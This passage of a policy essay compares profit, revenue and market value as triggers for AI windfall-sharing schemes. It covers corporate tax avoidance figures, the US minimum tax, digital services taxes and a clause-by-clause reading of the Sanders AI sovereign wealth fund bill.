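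Firms can also move profit between countries through transfer pricing, which means setting the prices that one part of a company charges another. Suppose an American firm transfers a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pays it $10 billion a year to use the patent. The firm's American profit falls by $10 billion and the subsidiary's rises by the same amount. When Gravelle wrote, the United States taxed much of such foreign income at 10.5 percent, half the domestic rate, so the arrangement could save up to $1.05 billion a year. In a common version that Gravelle describes, the subsidiary buys into the rights and then shares the cost of further research, which entitles it to the improvements as well.

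It is hard to tell how much profit firms shift this way, because American companies often do not disclose how much they earn in each low-tax country. One indication of the stakes is a US tax deduction meant to encourage firms to keep valuable rights at home, which applies to income they earn abroad from rights held in the United States. The deduction saved Alphabet $3.9 billion in 2025, according to *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, a database from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, an American research group that campaigns for higher corporate taxes.

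This shifting does not affect a scheme that uses consolidated worldwide profit, and O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company as well as its subsidiaries. But consolidation can miss profits earned by companies that no single parent controls. In American accounts, a parent includes all the income of companies it controls, its share of income from companies in which it owns 20 to 50 percent, and only the dividends from smaller holdings. If six technology firms each owned 16 percent of a laboratory that paid no dividends, its operating profit would appear in none of their accounts, and would trigger the obligation only if the laboratory crossed the threshold by itself.

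### How far taxable profit falls short

Using taxable profit as the trigger would be a mistake, even though the authorities already calculate and audit it. In 2025, four of the largest technology companies each paid less than 8 percent of their American pre-tax profit in federal tax, according to ITEP, although the statutory rate was 21 percent.

| Company | US pre-tax profit, 2025 | Federal tax as a share of that profit | Shortfall against 21% |
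|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $144.4 billion | 7.9% | $19.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $100.9 billion | 2.4% | $18.7 billion |
| Amazon | $89.0 billion | 1.4% | $17.5 billion |
| Meta | $79.4 billion | 3.6% | $13.9 billion |

Together they paid about $18 billion on $414 billion of profit, or 4.3 percent. *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (ITEP, 2026) reports that Nvidia also received $6.8 billion in tax breaks, and *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Tesla paid nothing. The technology firms are extreme cases, but low tax rates are widespread. The 706 profitable corporations ITEP examined paid an average of 10.4 percent, the lowest rate in more than 40 years of its studies.

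These rates compare one year's tax with one year's profit, so postponed tax looks the same as avoided tax. They also combine deductions, which reduce taxable profit, with credits, which reduce the tax itself. Only the deductions would affect a trigger based on taxable profit, but they are large. Faster depreciation cut Microsoft's tax by $12 billion. At a rate of 21 percent, that takes about $57 billion of extra deductions, which is more than half of Microsoft's American profit. Under a taxable-profit trigger, some of the world's most profitable companies would have appeared to be shrinking while they built AI infrastructure.

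### A profit trigger already in use

Since 2023 the United States has had a tax triggered by reported profit, the corporate alternative minimum tax, which applies to corporations whose profit averages at least $1 billion a year over three years. A foreign-owned company is liable if its worldwide group averages more than $1 billion and its American profit averages at least $100 million. A liable company pays the larger of its regular tax and 15 percent of the profit it reports to shareholders, after certain adjustments.

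The $1 billion threshold is far lower than the Windfall Clause's, which would have triggered the first payments at about $86 billion in 2018. Crossing it also causes a sudden jump in tax, because the 15 percent rate applies to all of a firm's adjusted profit, not just the part above $1 billion. A firm that paid no regular tax could owe up to $150 million more once it crossed the threshold, before any credits.

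Two of its rules would suit a windfall-sharing obligation. The three-year average stops a single good year from triggering the tax. Gravelle also explains that a firm that becomes liable stays liable unless the Treasury releases it, so a company can't escape by arranging one bad year after crossing the threshold. But averaging would only have spread out a charge like Anthropic's. Two years of $10 billion profits and one year with a $23 billion loss average to a loss of $1 billion a year.

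The corrections to book profit are less encouraging, because Congress wanted a measure that firms could not shrink with tax breaks but still allowed several of them. Firms may use tax depreciation instead of the slower depreciation in their accounts, and they may carry losses forward to offset up to 80 percent of profit in later years. Business credits, such as the research credit, can offset up to 75 percent of the combined regular and minimum tax.

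Suppose the invented firm with $30 billion of profit buys $20 billion of chips. It deducts $4 billion of that cost in its accounts this year, but the minimum tax lets it deduct the full $20 billion, which is $16 billion more, so its adjusted profit is $14 billion. If other deductions have eliminated its regular tax, it owes 15 percent of $14 billion, or $2.1 billion. With enough credits it could reduce that to $525 million, or 1.75 percent of the profit it reported to shareholders, which makes Amazon's 1.4 percent less surprising.

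Before these concessions, the tax was projected to raise $313 billion over ten years. Allowing tax depreciation, along with a smaller break for owners of broadcasting and mobile frequencies, cut the projection to $258 billion, and sparing companies owned by private equity funds cut it to $222 billion. That is still 5.8 percent of projected corporate tax revenue, but it would come from very few firms. About 250 of the Fortune 500 earned more than $1 billion, but two studies described by Gravelle estimate that only 78 or 90 companies would pay. In one of those studies, six companies paid about half the total.

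All these figures are forecasts from 2022, and the tax has become weaker since. The write-off that Congress restored in 2025 reduced the minimum tax too, because that tax uses whatever depreciation the tax code allows. Congress also added a deduction for some oil and gas drilling costs, which the FACT Coalition, a group that campaigns for corporate transparency, criticises in Thomson Reuters' *experts find profitable corporations paid little or no federal income tax*. The Treasury has issued notices on how companies should calculate their profit until it finishes the regulations. Bloomberg Government's *Who Won Gold with the Latest CAMT Guidance from Treasury?* (2026) counts four of these in 2025 and calls the next, Notice 2026-7, arguably the most favourable to taxpayers. According to the IRS's *Updates to 2025 Instructions for Form 4626*, that notice covers deductions for repairs, domestic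 research and certain assets acquired from other companies.

The research deduction explains Meta's odd first quarter. When the 2025 law passed, Meta recorded a $15.9 billion charge, mostly because it expected to owe the minimum tax and so get less use from deductions it had saved up. Notice 2026-7, an administrative notice that Congress did not vote on, later let Meta count research costs from earlier years against the minimum tax, and Meta reversed about $8 billion of the charge.

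Companies still lack final rules for the tax. A Treasury official said in January that the department would propose the full regulations again in late 2026 and aim to finish them in 2027 (Bloomberg Law, *Treasury Plans More Preliminary Guidance on Book-Income Tax*, 2026). In September, American accountants asked for changes to the interim rules for companies in financial trouble (O'Bannon, *AICPA Requests Modifications to Interim CAMT Guidance Application for Financially Troubled Companies*, 2026). The tax also seems to reach few of the companies that prepare for it. In a survey of 64 corporate tax professionals, chosen because they were interested in the tax or might be liable for it, only 23.4 percent worked for companies that had ever paid it (Bloomberg Government, *The New CAMT Does Not Meaningfully Alter Corporate Tax Outcomes*).

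The minimum tax shows that a threshold on reported profit can work, but that the definition of profit tends to erode once large sums depend on it. A windfall-sharing contract could resist this erosion better than a statute if it named a line in the audited accounts and allowed no corrections beyond those in the original text. The contract would also need a rule for changes in accounting standards. It might let either side ask an independent accountant to restore the old treatment whenever a new standard moved profit by more than a few percent.

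### Whether a large share kills good investments

Critics of the Windfall Clause argue that it would stop firms from making investments that benefit everyone. In one example, a fairly risky project earns a very attractive 20 percent a year before tax. Corporate tax takes about 25 percent of the profit and the clause takes 50 percent. That leaves the firm with a 5 percent return, less than investors demand for the risk, so it drops the project.

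The arithmetic is correct under its assumptions. A $100 investment earns $20. The firm pays $5 in tax and $10 under the clause, which leaves it $5. This assumes the firm cannot deduct its donation from its taxable profit. If it can, the tax falls to $2.50 and the firm keeps $7.50, which is still a poor return.

But the 50 percent rate applies only to profit above 10 percent of GWP, a level that O'Keefe and colleagues find hard to imagine any firm reaching. In the 20 percent bracket, the firm pays $5 in tax and $4 under the clause and keeps $11, compared with $15 without the clause. If investors require a 10 percent return after all charges, a firm with no obligation will accept any project that earns at least 13.3 percent before tax. In the 20 percent bracket the project must earn 18.2 percent, and in the 50 percent bracket 40 percent. So the clause would prevent some good investments in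 the lower bracket and a great many in the higher one, though a project that earned 60 percent would go ahead in either.

The example omits the timing of deductions, which matters just as much. Suppose a firm in the 50 percent bracket spends $100 on research and deducts it immediately under both the tax and the clause. Its tax falls by $25 and its donation by $50, so the project costs the firm $25. If the project then earns $20 a year, the firm keeps $5, a 20 percent return on its $25. It would earn the same return without the tax and the clause, because together they reduce both its cost and its income by three-quarters. The objection still largely applies to chips and buildings, which firms deduct slowly in their accounts.

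This relief depends on the firm being in the same bracket when it spends as when it earns. A young AI company usually spends while it is making losses, when a deduction saves it nothing under the clause, and earns years later, when its rate is 20 or 50 percent. The illustrative schedule treats each year separately, so the early losses don't reduce what the firm owes later. A drafter could fix much of this by letting firms carry losses forward, as the American minimum tax does, but that would further delay the first payment.

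O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause affects only extremely unlikely profits, which make up little of a firm's value today, and that a 50 percent cap leaves room for investment even at the highest profit levels. The first reply, like their legal argument, weakens as the windfall comes closer, which is when the firm's investments will be largest. The second does not resolve the example, since a project can be worthwhile for society but not for the firm once it has paid its share. They also argue that, once a firm is earning a windfall, sharing the gains matters more than encouraging further innovation. This seems too quick, because a firm earning several percent of GWP might be close to inventions worth more than everything it has sold so far.

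Economic theory gives the objection some support. Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd showed that, under certain assumptions, the best long-run tax on income from capital is zero, because people save and invest less when the return falls, which eventually lowers wages too. But a levy on economic rent, meaning income beyond what was needed to bring the investment about, does not discourage investment, so the effect of a windfall levy depends on how much of the profit is rent. If a firm earns trillions because it reached a powerful technology first and nobody can compete with it, much of the profit is probably rent. If it earns them by building ever more data centres at ordinary returns, very little is. A profit figure does not show which case applies, although a scheme could exempt a normal return on the money invested and charge a higher rate on the rest.

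### Paying late

The best argument for using profit as the trigger is that firms would rarely owe money they do not have. A retailer with thin margins would owe little or nothing, however much it sold, and a firm's obligation would end if it stopped making a profit. Governments have also based emergency taxes on profit, as with the wartime excess profits taxes. Of the three basic measures, profit best suits a threshold set as a share of GWP.

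The great disadvantage of a profit trigger is that a firm can owe nothing for years while it grows. Suppose gross world product is $100 trillion, and a firm with $50 billion of revenue doubles its sales every year and spends all its income on research. After five years its revenue is $1.6 trillion, more than any company has ever had, and it has reported no profit. It then cuts its spending and keeps 30 percent of its revenue as profit, or $480 billion. Under the Windfall Clause schedule, it makes its first payment, of $3.8 billion.

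A company's profit can fall while its revenue grows quickly. Meta (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its revenue grew by 28 percent and its costs by 55 percent, so its operating profit fell by 8 percent. Measured by profit, Meta would have appeared to be in decline. Anthropic's operating result went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, while its revenue grew by 47 percent.

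A loss does not always mean that a firm cannot pay, either. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its investors and lenders meant most of that for computing, and the company had already committed to spending about $895 billion, so an obligation to pay cash would have competed directly with its growth. That is little evidence that it could not pay, but it is a reason to let it pay later or in shares.

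Waiting can even benefit the recipients, because their share stays invested in the firm, where it may earn more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm owes 20 percent of its profit and earns $10 billion. If it takes the $10 billion as profit, it pays the recipients $2 billion, which grows to about $3.3 billion after ten years at 5 percent a year. If it puts the $10 billion into research instead and the money grows by 15 percent a year, it has about $40 billion after ten years. If the firm then takes all of that as profit, the recipients get about $8 billion.

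But they have no say in the loan, and they bear the risk that the research fails or that the firm, by then far more powerful, breaks its promise. People who lose their jobs in the second year also need help that year. A profit trigger is therefore well suited to a fund that can wait and has an enforceable contract, but poorly suited to a scheme for displaced workers.

A drafter can bring the payments forward by limiting what firms may deduct. For example, the trigger could disallow deductions for any increase in research spending beyond 20 percent a year. The firm with doubling sales would then cross the threshold much sooner, but it would owe money it had already spent, and its managers would have a reason to relabel research as something else. The trigger could also combine profit margin with revenue, so that a very large firm cannot avoid the obligation just by spending everything it earns.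 Both changes give up some of profit's main advantage, because a measure that leaves out more of a company's costs is a worse guide to what the company can afford.

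## Revenue as the trigger, and separating AI sales from other sales

A revenue trigger would apply to a fast-growing AI company years before a profit trigger, and the company would have fewer ways to avoid it. But revenue is measured before costs, so it gives little idea of what a company can afford to pay. Many of the largest AI developers also sell advertisements, software or groceries, so somebody has to decide which of their sales come from AI.

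### Hard to hide, but no guide to costs

To check a firm's profit, a tax inspector has to judge whether its costs were real and which year they belong to. Revenue is calculated before costs are subtracted, so a firm can't lower it by exaggerating them. Every sale also appears in the customer's records, which the inspector can compare with the firm's. Business customers have a reason to record their purchases, because they can deduct them from their taxable income.

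Measuring revenue still leaves some room for judgement. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $100 million for access to a laboratory's AI model, and the cloud company keeps $20 million and passes on the rest. The laboratory's revenue is $100 million if it counts as the seller, but $80 million if the cloud company does. A laboratory near a threshold could rewrite its contracts to get the lower figure, or postpone a December delivery to January. These adjustments are small compared with those a firm can make to its profit.

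A more serious problem is that revenue leaves out costs. Two firms could each sell $200 billion a year, one with a retailer's thin margins and the other with the high margins of a chip designer that has few rivals.

| | Firm with a 5% margin | Firm with a 55% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Profit | $10 billion | $110 billion |
| Levy of 2% of revenue | $4 billion | $4 billion |
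| That levy as a share of profit | 40% | 3.6% |
| Levy of 10% of profit | $1 billion | $11 billion |

A revenue trigger treats firms with the same revenue alike, even if their profits differ. If the levy is also calculated on revenue, it takes the largest share of profit from the least profitable firms, and a 2 percent levy would exceed the entire profit of a firm with a margin below 2 percent. Calculating the levy on profit removes this unfairness but collects nothing from a company that makes a loss.

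In *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (2015), the economist Michael Best and four colleagues used Pakistani companies' tax returns to measure what a government gains and loses by taxing revenue. These companies had to pay 35 percent of their profit or 0.5 percent of their revenue, whichever was larger. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43 percent of revenue. Above that margin, a company that invents 100 rupees of costs saves 35 rupees of tax. Below it, invented costs save nothing, because the company pays tax on its revenue. A dishonest company therefore has a reason to exaggerate its costs until its reported margin falls to 1.43 percent, but no further.

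The returns show an excess of companies at exactly that margin. A turnover tax of 0.5 percent gives a company little reason to change what it produces, so Best and colleagues attribute most of the excess to evasion. They estimate that taxing turnover instead of profit reduces evasion by up to 60–70 percent of corporate income.

A turnover tax also prevents some worthwhile sales. If a company spends 99.70 rupees to supply something it sells for 100, a profit tax leaves it slightly better off, but a turnover tax of half a rupee turns the sale into a loss. In the researchers' model, the reduction in evasion far outweighed this distortion. Switching from profit to turnover raised 74 percent more tax without lowering companies' total after-tax profits.

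The gain would probably be smaller for American technology companies, which lower their taxes mostly with legal deductions rather than invented costs. Pakistan's design may be more useful than the estimate. A windfall-sharing scheme could require firms to pay the larger of 20 percent of profit and 1 percent of revenue. Under this rule, the firm in the earlier example that doubled its sales for five years and reported no profit would have owed $16 billion in the fifth year. It would have had to cut its research or raise money to pay.

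### Digital services taxes

Several governments already use revenue triggers for large technology companies, in the form of digital services taxes. These taxes take a small percentage of the revenue a company earns from a country's users, typically through online advertising, marketplaces or social media. Governments introduced them because a company can move its profits to a low-tax country but not its users. Governments planned to keep the taxes only until an international agreement, known as Amount A, replaced them.

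| Country | Rate when introduced | Worldwide revenue threshold | Domestic threshold | Receipts in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | £500 million | £25 million | $1.25 billion |
| France | 3% | €750 million | €25 million | $875 million |
| Italy | 3% | €750 million | None since 2025 | $720 million |
| Spain | 3% | €750 million | €3 million | $463 million |
| Austria | 5% | €750 million | €25 million | $155 million |

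The receipt figures come from Wham (2026), *CCIA Releases Report on Cost, Status of Key Digital Services Taxes*, a press release from a technology trade association that opposes the taxes. The release puts the total for the five countries at about $3.6 billion, a record and 20 percent more than in 2024, although the separate figures add up to slightly less than $3.5 billion. These sums are small for companies of this size. Britain's receipts imply more than $60 billion of taxed sales.

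Britain exempts the first £25 million of domestic revenue, so its domestic threshold is a kink, but its worldwide threshold is a notch. A group with £200 million of British digital revenue owes nothing if its worldwide digital revenue is £499 million, and £3.5 million if it is £501 million. Britain also lets groups with very low margins pay less, and groups that make a loss on their British users pay nothing. This relief makes the tax fairer, but it requires the profit calculation that a revenue tax was supposed to avoid.

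The companies passed on at least part of the cost of the tax. Google added a 2 percent surcharge to advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised the fees it charges British sellers by 2 percent. Customers may not bear the whole tax, since an advertiser with a fixed budget may bid less once Google adds the fee. One speaker quoted by Bloomberg Government expects consumers to end up paying any excise tax on AI too. Brookings' *Future tax policy* is more favourable to taxes on AI services that consumers buy, because they work like other consumption taxes and do not deter companies from investing. Passing on the cost is harmless if a government wants to tax consumption, but it defeats a scheme meant to take part of the companies' gains.

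These taxes have also caused a trade dispute. Wham complains that revenue thresholds select almost only large American firms. On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, whatever trade deal it has signed (Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026)). More than a dozen countries had such taxes by then. The European Union refused to give way (Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026)). The five taxes in the table were still in force in late July. Canada had abandoned its tax a year earlier to restart trade talks with Washington.

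A government outside the United States that set a high revenue threshold for AI companies would probably face the same complaint, since most of the companies above the threshold would be American. An American statute or a contract that the companies sign voluntarily would avoid that problem.

### Revenue or computing power

Legislators have considered other measures of an AI developer's size, such as the cost of training a model or the number of calculations the training takes. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that revenue is a better measure. They are discussing which companies should have to obey AI regulations, rather than which should share their gains. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups. Startups often spend heavily for years before they sell much, so the firm benefits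 from rules that exempt companies until their sales are large.

Appenzeller and Perault object to using training costs as the measure because several companies often contribute to one model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made one of its smaller models by training an existing Meta model on the output of a larger DeepSeek model. They estimate that this last step cost under $1,000, while all the research behind the model cost the two companies roughly $1 billion. A limit based on computing power has a different weakness, because it may at first apply to only a few exceptional models but comes to apply to ordinary ones as computers improve.

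Revenue can be attributed to a single company and appears in its accounts, and Appenzeller and Perault add that a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. They concede that this reasoning fails when the threshold is low, because a startup with substantial revenue may have even higher costs. They criticise a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold and prefer figures such as $100 billion, from a Texas proposal, or $550 billion, from a federal competition bill that counted market value as well as sales.

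The argument that revenue is simple to measure holds for a company's total revenue, but it is much weaker if a law counts only revenue from AI, because the law must then define AI revenue. The other main point, that revenue comes late in a company's development, is an advantage for a regulator trying to spare startups but a drawback for a scheme meant to identify powerful companies early.

### The Sanders bill, clause by clause

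Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, applies to any corporation or partnership whose AI businesses have gross receipts of more than $200 million in a calendar year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in little more than a day. A firm slightly below the threshold has a very strong incentive to stay there, because its owners can lose half of the company if it sells one dollar more.

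A company cannot avoid the obligation by splitting into smaller ones, because the bill adds together the AI receipts of all businesses under common control. It relies on an existing tax rule that generally defines common control as ownership of more than half. Ten subsidiaries with $30 million of AI sales each would have a combined $300 million, and all ten would be liable. Minority stakes do not count, so a technology company that owned 30 percent of a laboratory would not have to include the laboratory's sales.

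The liable company must issue enough new shares for the government to hold half of the total. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that a company with 100 shares therefore issues another 100, not 50. Nobody has to value the company to calculate the tax, because the bill sets it as a number of shares.

The new shares must match the existing ones class by class because the classes carry different voting power. In the earlier example of the founder with ten-vote shares, a public fund would receive 100 million ten-vote shares and 900 million one-vote shares. The fund would then hold half of the votes, and the founder's portion of the votes would fall from 53 percent to 26 percent.

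The company pays the tax once, but it must also give the fund one free share for every share it later issues, including stock it delivers to employees under awards granted before the tax. Suppose a company worth $600 billion has paid the tax and now raises $30 billion by selling shares to investors. The company is then worth $630 billion, and the fund owns half, or $315 billion. The fund has gained $15 billion without investing anything, and the earlier private shareholders have lost the same amount. In effect, the matching clause is a 50 percent tax on new capital. For a laboratory that depends on investors to pay for computing, the clause could matter more than the original tax, and it would encourage the company to borrow instead.

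The clause on buybacks is less carefully drafted. To stop a company from shrinking its share count just before it pays, the clause says that repurchases do not reduce the number of shares used to calculate the tax. But if a company that has bought back 400 million of its original billion shares must still issue a billion new ones, the fund will own 62.5 percent of the company, although another clause sets its stake at 50 percent. The bill sets no limit on how far back buybacks count. A buyback after the tax can also raise the fund's stake above 50 percent. If private investors and the fund hold a billion shares each and the company buys 200 million from the private investors, the fund's stake rises to 56 percent.

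### What counts as an AI business

The bill covers businesses engaged in "activities related to" AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics.

A data centre qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also qualifies, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Computing infrastructure means chips, and products containing them, that "will be used" in an AI data centre or to train or run models at scale. Advanced robotics covers machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks at least partly on their own.

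The bill defines AI services as developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 calculations. Ten thousand chips averaging 400 trillion calculations a second each could do this in about a month. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The Treasury would adjust the bill's limit every year as training methods improve, which partly answers Appenzeller and Perault's objection to fixed limits. However, the bill does not specify whether a company that modifies an existing model must count the calculations that went into the original. If only the new calculations count, DeepSeek's thousand-dollar step would fall far below the limit.

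The words "related to" could extend the tax well beyond technology companies. A construction firm that builds $300 million of AI data centres a year is surely doing related work, and perhaps so is an electricity company that supplies those data centres. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* predicts that the bill will cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as the AI laboratories.

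A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The Bell System had two years between agreeing to its break-up and completing it. The AI company could not own or finance other businesses, belong to a company that has them, share directors with them or form joint ventures with them. The tax would then apply only to the AI company. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* calls the separation requirement "massively destabilizing". Read literally, the ban on owners with other businesses might even exclude pension funds, which is surely unintended.

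To catch companies that understate their sales, the bill would require large buyers of AI products to report what they bought and from whom. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* gives the minimum as $25 million of purchases. Buyers owe no tax on these purchases, so they have little reason to lie. But the reports would not cover subscriptions sold to millions of households, and buyers would have to apply the same difficult definitions as sellers. A company that transferred too few shares would have to raise the public stake to about 60 percent.

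### Supporters and critics of the bill

In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz designed the tax on which Sanders based the bill. They first argue that profit taxes are weak because, unlike an excise tax, they don't apply in a year of losses. They also argue, as Sanders does, that the public is entitled to a share of the returns because AI companies built their models from material the public created, often without consent.

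In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the burden to fall mainly on shareholders. This is plausible for the initial tax, because issuing shares does not make it more expensive to serve a customer. A tax on each sale does add to that expense, which is why Google and Amazon could raise their charges when digital services taxes arrived. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz grant in *Sharing the Algorithm* that diluting investors' stakes would reduce investment in AI. If so, customers might still bear a burden in the long run, through slower improvement or less competition. *Sharing the Algorithm* also recommended against taking a controlling stake, while the bill takes half.

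The public might have to wait a long time for money. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders predicts a first annual payment of more than $1,000 per person, from a distribution of 5 percent of the fund, or $350 billion a year. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) is sympathetic to public ownership but notes that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise cash and would gradually lose its stake. But under the bill, no payment shall require a sale. Without sales, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion as its half. The total is about 1.7 times the combined American pre-tax profit of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta in 2025.

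Other critics object to the government's role as owner. The Cato Institute's Tad DeHaven, quoted by Thomson Reuters, argues that the government cannot regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them. American Action Forum warns that one owner with directors on the boards of all the main competitors could weaken competition. The bill prohibits the fund from coordinating rivals, but this would be hard to enforce, since all its directors must pursue the same goals. Avi-Yonah adds that if AI causes serious harm, voters may blame the government because it owned half the industry. Axios notes that many shareholders who would lose half their stakes are ordinary Americans saving for retirement.

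Few of these objections concern the trigger. A drafter could keep the $200 million threshold but take only 5 percent of the company, in nonvoting shares, or keep the 50 percent stake but apply it only to companies with $50 billion of AI revenue. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call, but Trump has also expressed interest in giving the public a stake in AI companies.

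### Deciding which sales are AI sales

Attribution means deciding what part of a firm's revenue or profit comes from AI. For a large firm, it hardly affects whether the Sanders bill applies, because a company with $100 billion of revenue passes the threshold if 0.2 percent of its sales come from AI. It affects the size of the payment much more, because the government takes half of the AI business and none of the rest.

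This gives shareholders a reason to move value out of the AI business before the separation. Suppose a company's AI business is worth $400 billion and its other businesses are worth $200 billion. The tax would cost shareholders $200 billion. But if the AI business first shifts $100 billion of value to the others by signing a long contract to supply them at below-market prices, the tax falls to $150 billion. *Sharing the Algorithm* anticipates this kind of manipulation when a company pays with shares in a specially created AI entity, because the entity has no outside shareholders to object.

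Chip sales are hard to classify because the seller may not know how the buyer will use the chips. The same processor can train a language model or forecast the weather, and a distributor may resell it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest treating a supplier as an AI firm if it gets more than a set share of its revenue from companies already classified as AI firms. This avoids tracing each chip, but a supplier could stay below the threshold by selling through an intermediary or merging with an unrelated business.

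Revenue along a supply chain also includes the same money more than once. If a chipmaker sells $10 billion of chips to a cloud company, which rents them to a laboratory for $15 billion, and the laboratory sells $20 billion of AI services, the three report $45 billion of revenue in total. One company that did all three jobs would report $20 billion. A levy of 5 percent of revenue would cost the three separate companies $2.25 billion and the combined company $1 billion, so it would reward mergers that concentrate the industry.

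A cloud company rents out ordinary computing as well as AI chips, often to the same customer. Suppose AI laboratories pay it $30 billion for AI chips and $20 billion for storage and networking. Its AI revenue is $30 billion if only AI chips count, or $50 billion if all sales to AI laboratories count. The bill's test for data centres instead depends partly on electricity and cooling. An inspector can check those easily, but a liquid-cooled building would qualify even if it ran only payroll software.

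AI revenue is even harder to separate in advertising, because customers pay for advertisements, not AI. Suppose better AI raises an advertising company's revenue from $100 billion to $115 billion. Its AI revenue could be zero, because it sells no AI, or $15 billion, because the better AI added that much, or $115 billion, because AI selects every advertisement. The $15 billion figure seems the most reasonable, and the company can estimate it by switching off the new system for a random sample of users. But this experiment measures only the effect of giving a few users the old system. If the company abandoned AI altogether while its rivals kept it, it might lose far more than $15 billion.

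The forced separation would solve this problem. If an advertising company had to buy its AI from an independent company, the two would agree on a price, and that price would be the AI revenue. A less drastic law could require the company to record an internal price and defend it to the tax authorities, but transfer pricing between countries shows that the company would still have a lot of freedom in setting that price.

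For AI bundled into another product, a drafter could start from accounting rules, which generally divide a bundle's price in proportion to what each part would cost separately. If office software costs $30 a month, an AI assistant costs $20 and the two together cost $40, the assistant's share is $16. The drafter could instead count only the extra $10 that customers pay to add the assistant to the software. A company can undermine both methods if it stops selling the products separately, includes the assistant "free" and raises the price of the whole package. The drafter could then split revenue in proportion to computing costs, but that would exaggerate the AI share if AI took a lot of computing and added little that customers would pay for.

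AI companies also invest in their own customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory that spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker's revenue rises by $10 billion, although it has in effect exchanged chips for shares. If the laboratory fails, the chipmaker will have given the chips away. A scheme concerned mainly with ability to pay could therefore subtract a firm's investments in a customer from its sales to that customer. This would be a mistake if the scheme is concerned mainly with power, because the chipmaker has gained both a customer and a stake in it. Firms could also understate their revenue by swapping computing for access to a model without sending an invoice, so a scheme should count barter at market prices.

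Attributing profit requires all of these decisions, plus a decision about how to divide the costs that AI shares with the rest of the firm. Suppose $20 billion of the invented firm's $100 billion revenue comes from AI. Of its $70 billion in costs, $5 billion belongs only to AI, $25 billion only to other products, and $40 billion to both. If the firm divides the shared costs by revenue, AI bears $8 billion of them and earns $7 billion. If it divides them by use of computing, and AI uses 60 percent, AI loses $9 billion. If it divides them by staff, and AI has 10 percent, AI earns $11 billion. An accountant could defend any of the three methods, so a trigger based on AI profit would leave the outcome largely to the firm.

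A drafter can avoid most of these disputes by counting a company's whole revenue once its AI sales pass a modest figure. Attribution would then matter only for companies near that figure, and other companies would gain nothing by moving value between divisions. But a supermarket chain with a small AI division could cross the windfall threshold because of its grocery sales, so this rule suits a scheme that takes payment from profit better.

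## Market value as the trigger

Profit and revenue measure what a firm has already earned or sold. Market value is the price investors put on the firm's expected future earnings, so it can pass a threshold years before the firm makes any profit. It can also pass the threshold because investors have overestimated those earnings.

### What a share price counts

In theory, a company's shares are worth all the cash it will ever pay its shareholders, with later payments counting for less because investors want a return for waiting and for bearing risk. If the company will pay out D next year, its payouts then grow at a yearly rate g forever, and investors demand a yearly return r, the shares are worth D/(r − g).

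Suppose a firm will distribute $40 billion next year, its distributions will grow 4 percent a year, and investors require an 8 percent return. It is worth $40 billion divided by 0.04, or $1 trillion. A second firm has the same prospects but will spend everything on research for five years and distribute its first $40 billion in the sixth, so it is worth $681 billion today. A threshold of $600 billion in market value would apply to it at once, whereas a profit trigger would not apply for five years. If investors think the second firm has only a 50 percent chance of succeeding and will otherwise be worthless, its value falls to about $340 billion. Market value therefore rises as a windfall becomes more likely.

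One weakness of this trigger is that market value depends on interest rates. If rates fall and investors accept a 7 percent return instead of 8, the same formula puts the first firm's value a third higher, at $1.33 trillion, although nothing about its business has changed.

Anthropic shows how far a company's market value can exceed its profit. It made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and on 19 November its shares began trading at $111.50, above the offer price of $83. At the day's high the company was worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97, which implies a value of roughly $1.7 trillion.

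O'Keefe and colleagues find market value promising because a firm can hardly push it down without upsetting its shareholders. A lower share price makes all shareholders poorer, usually including the firm's managers.

This protection works only against methods that destroy value. If a company worth $1 trillion pays its shareholders a dividend of $100 billion, its market value falls to about $900 billion, but the shareholders have the cash. To prevent this, a drafter could add back whatever the firm has distributed in the last few years.

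O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a trigger based on market value could make a firm owe money in a year without profit. A 2.5 percent levy on Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading would be about $42 billion, while its revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion. Using market value can also bring the payment date forward, which weakens their legal argument for the Windfall Clause because the obligation is less remote.

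### Paying in shares

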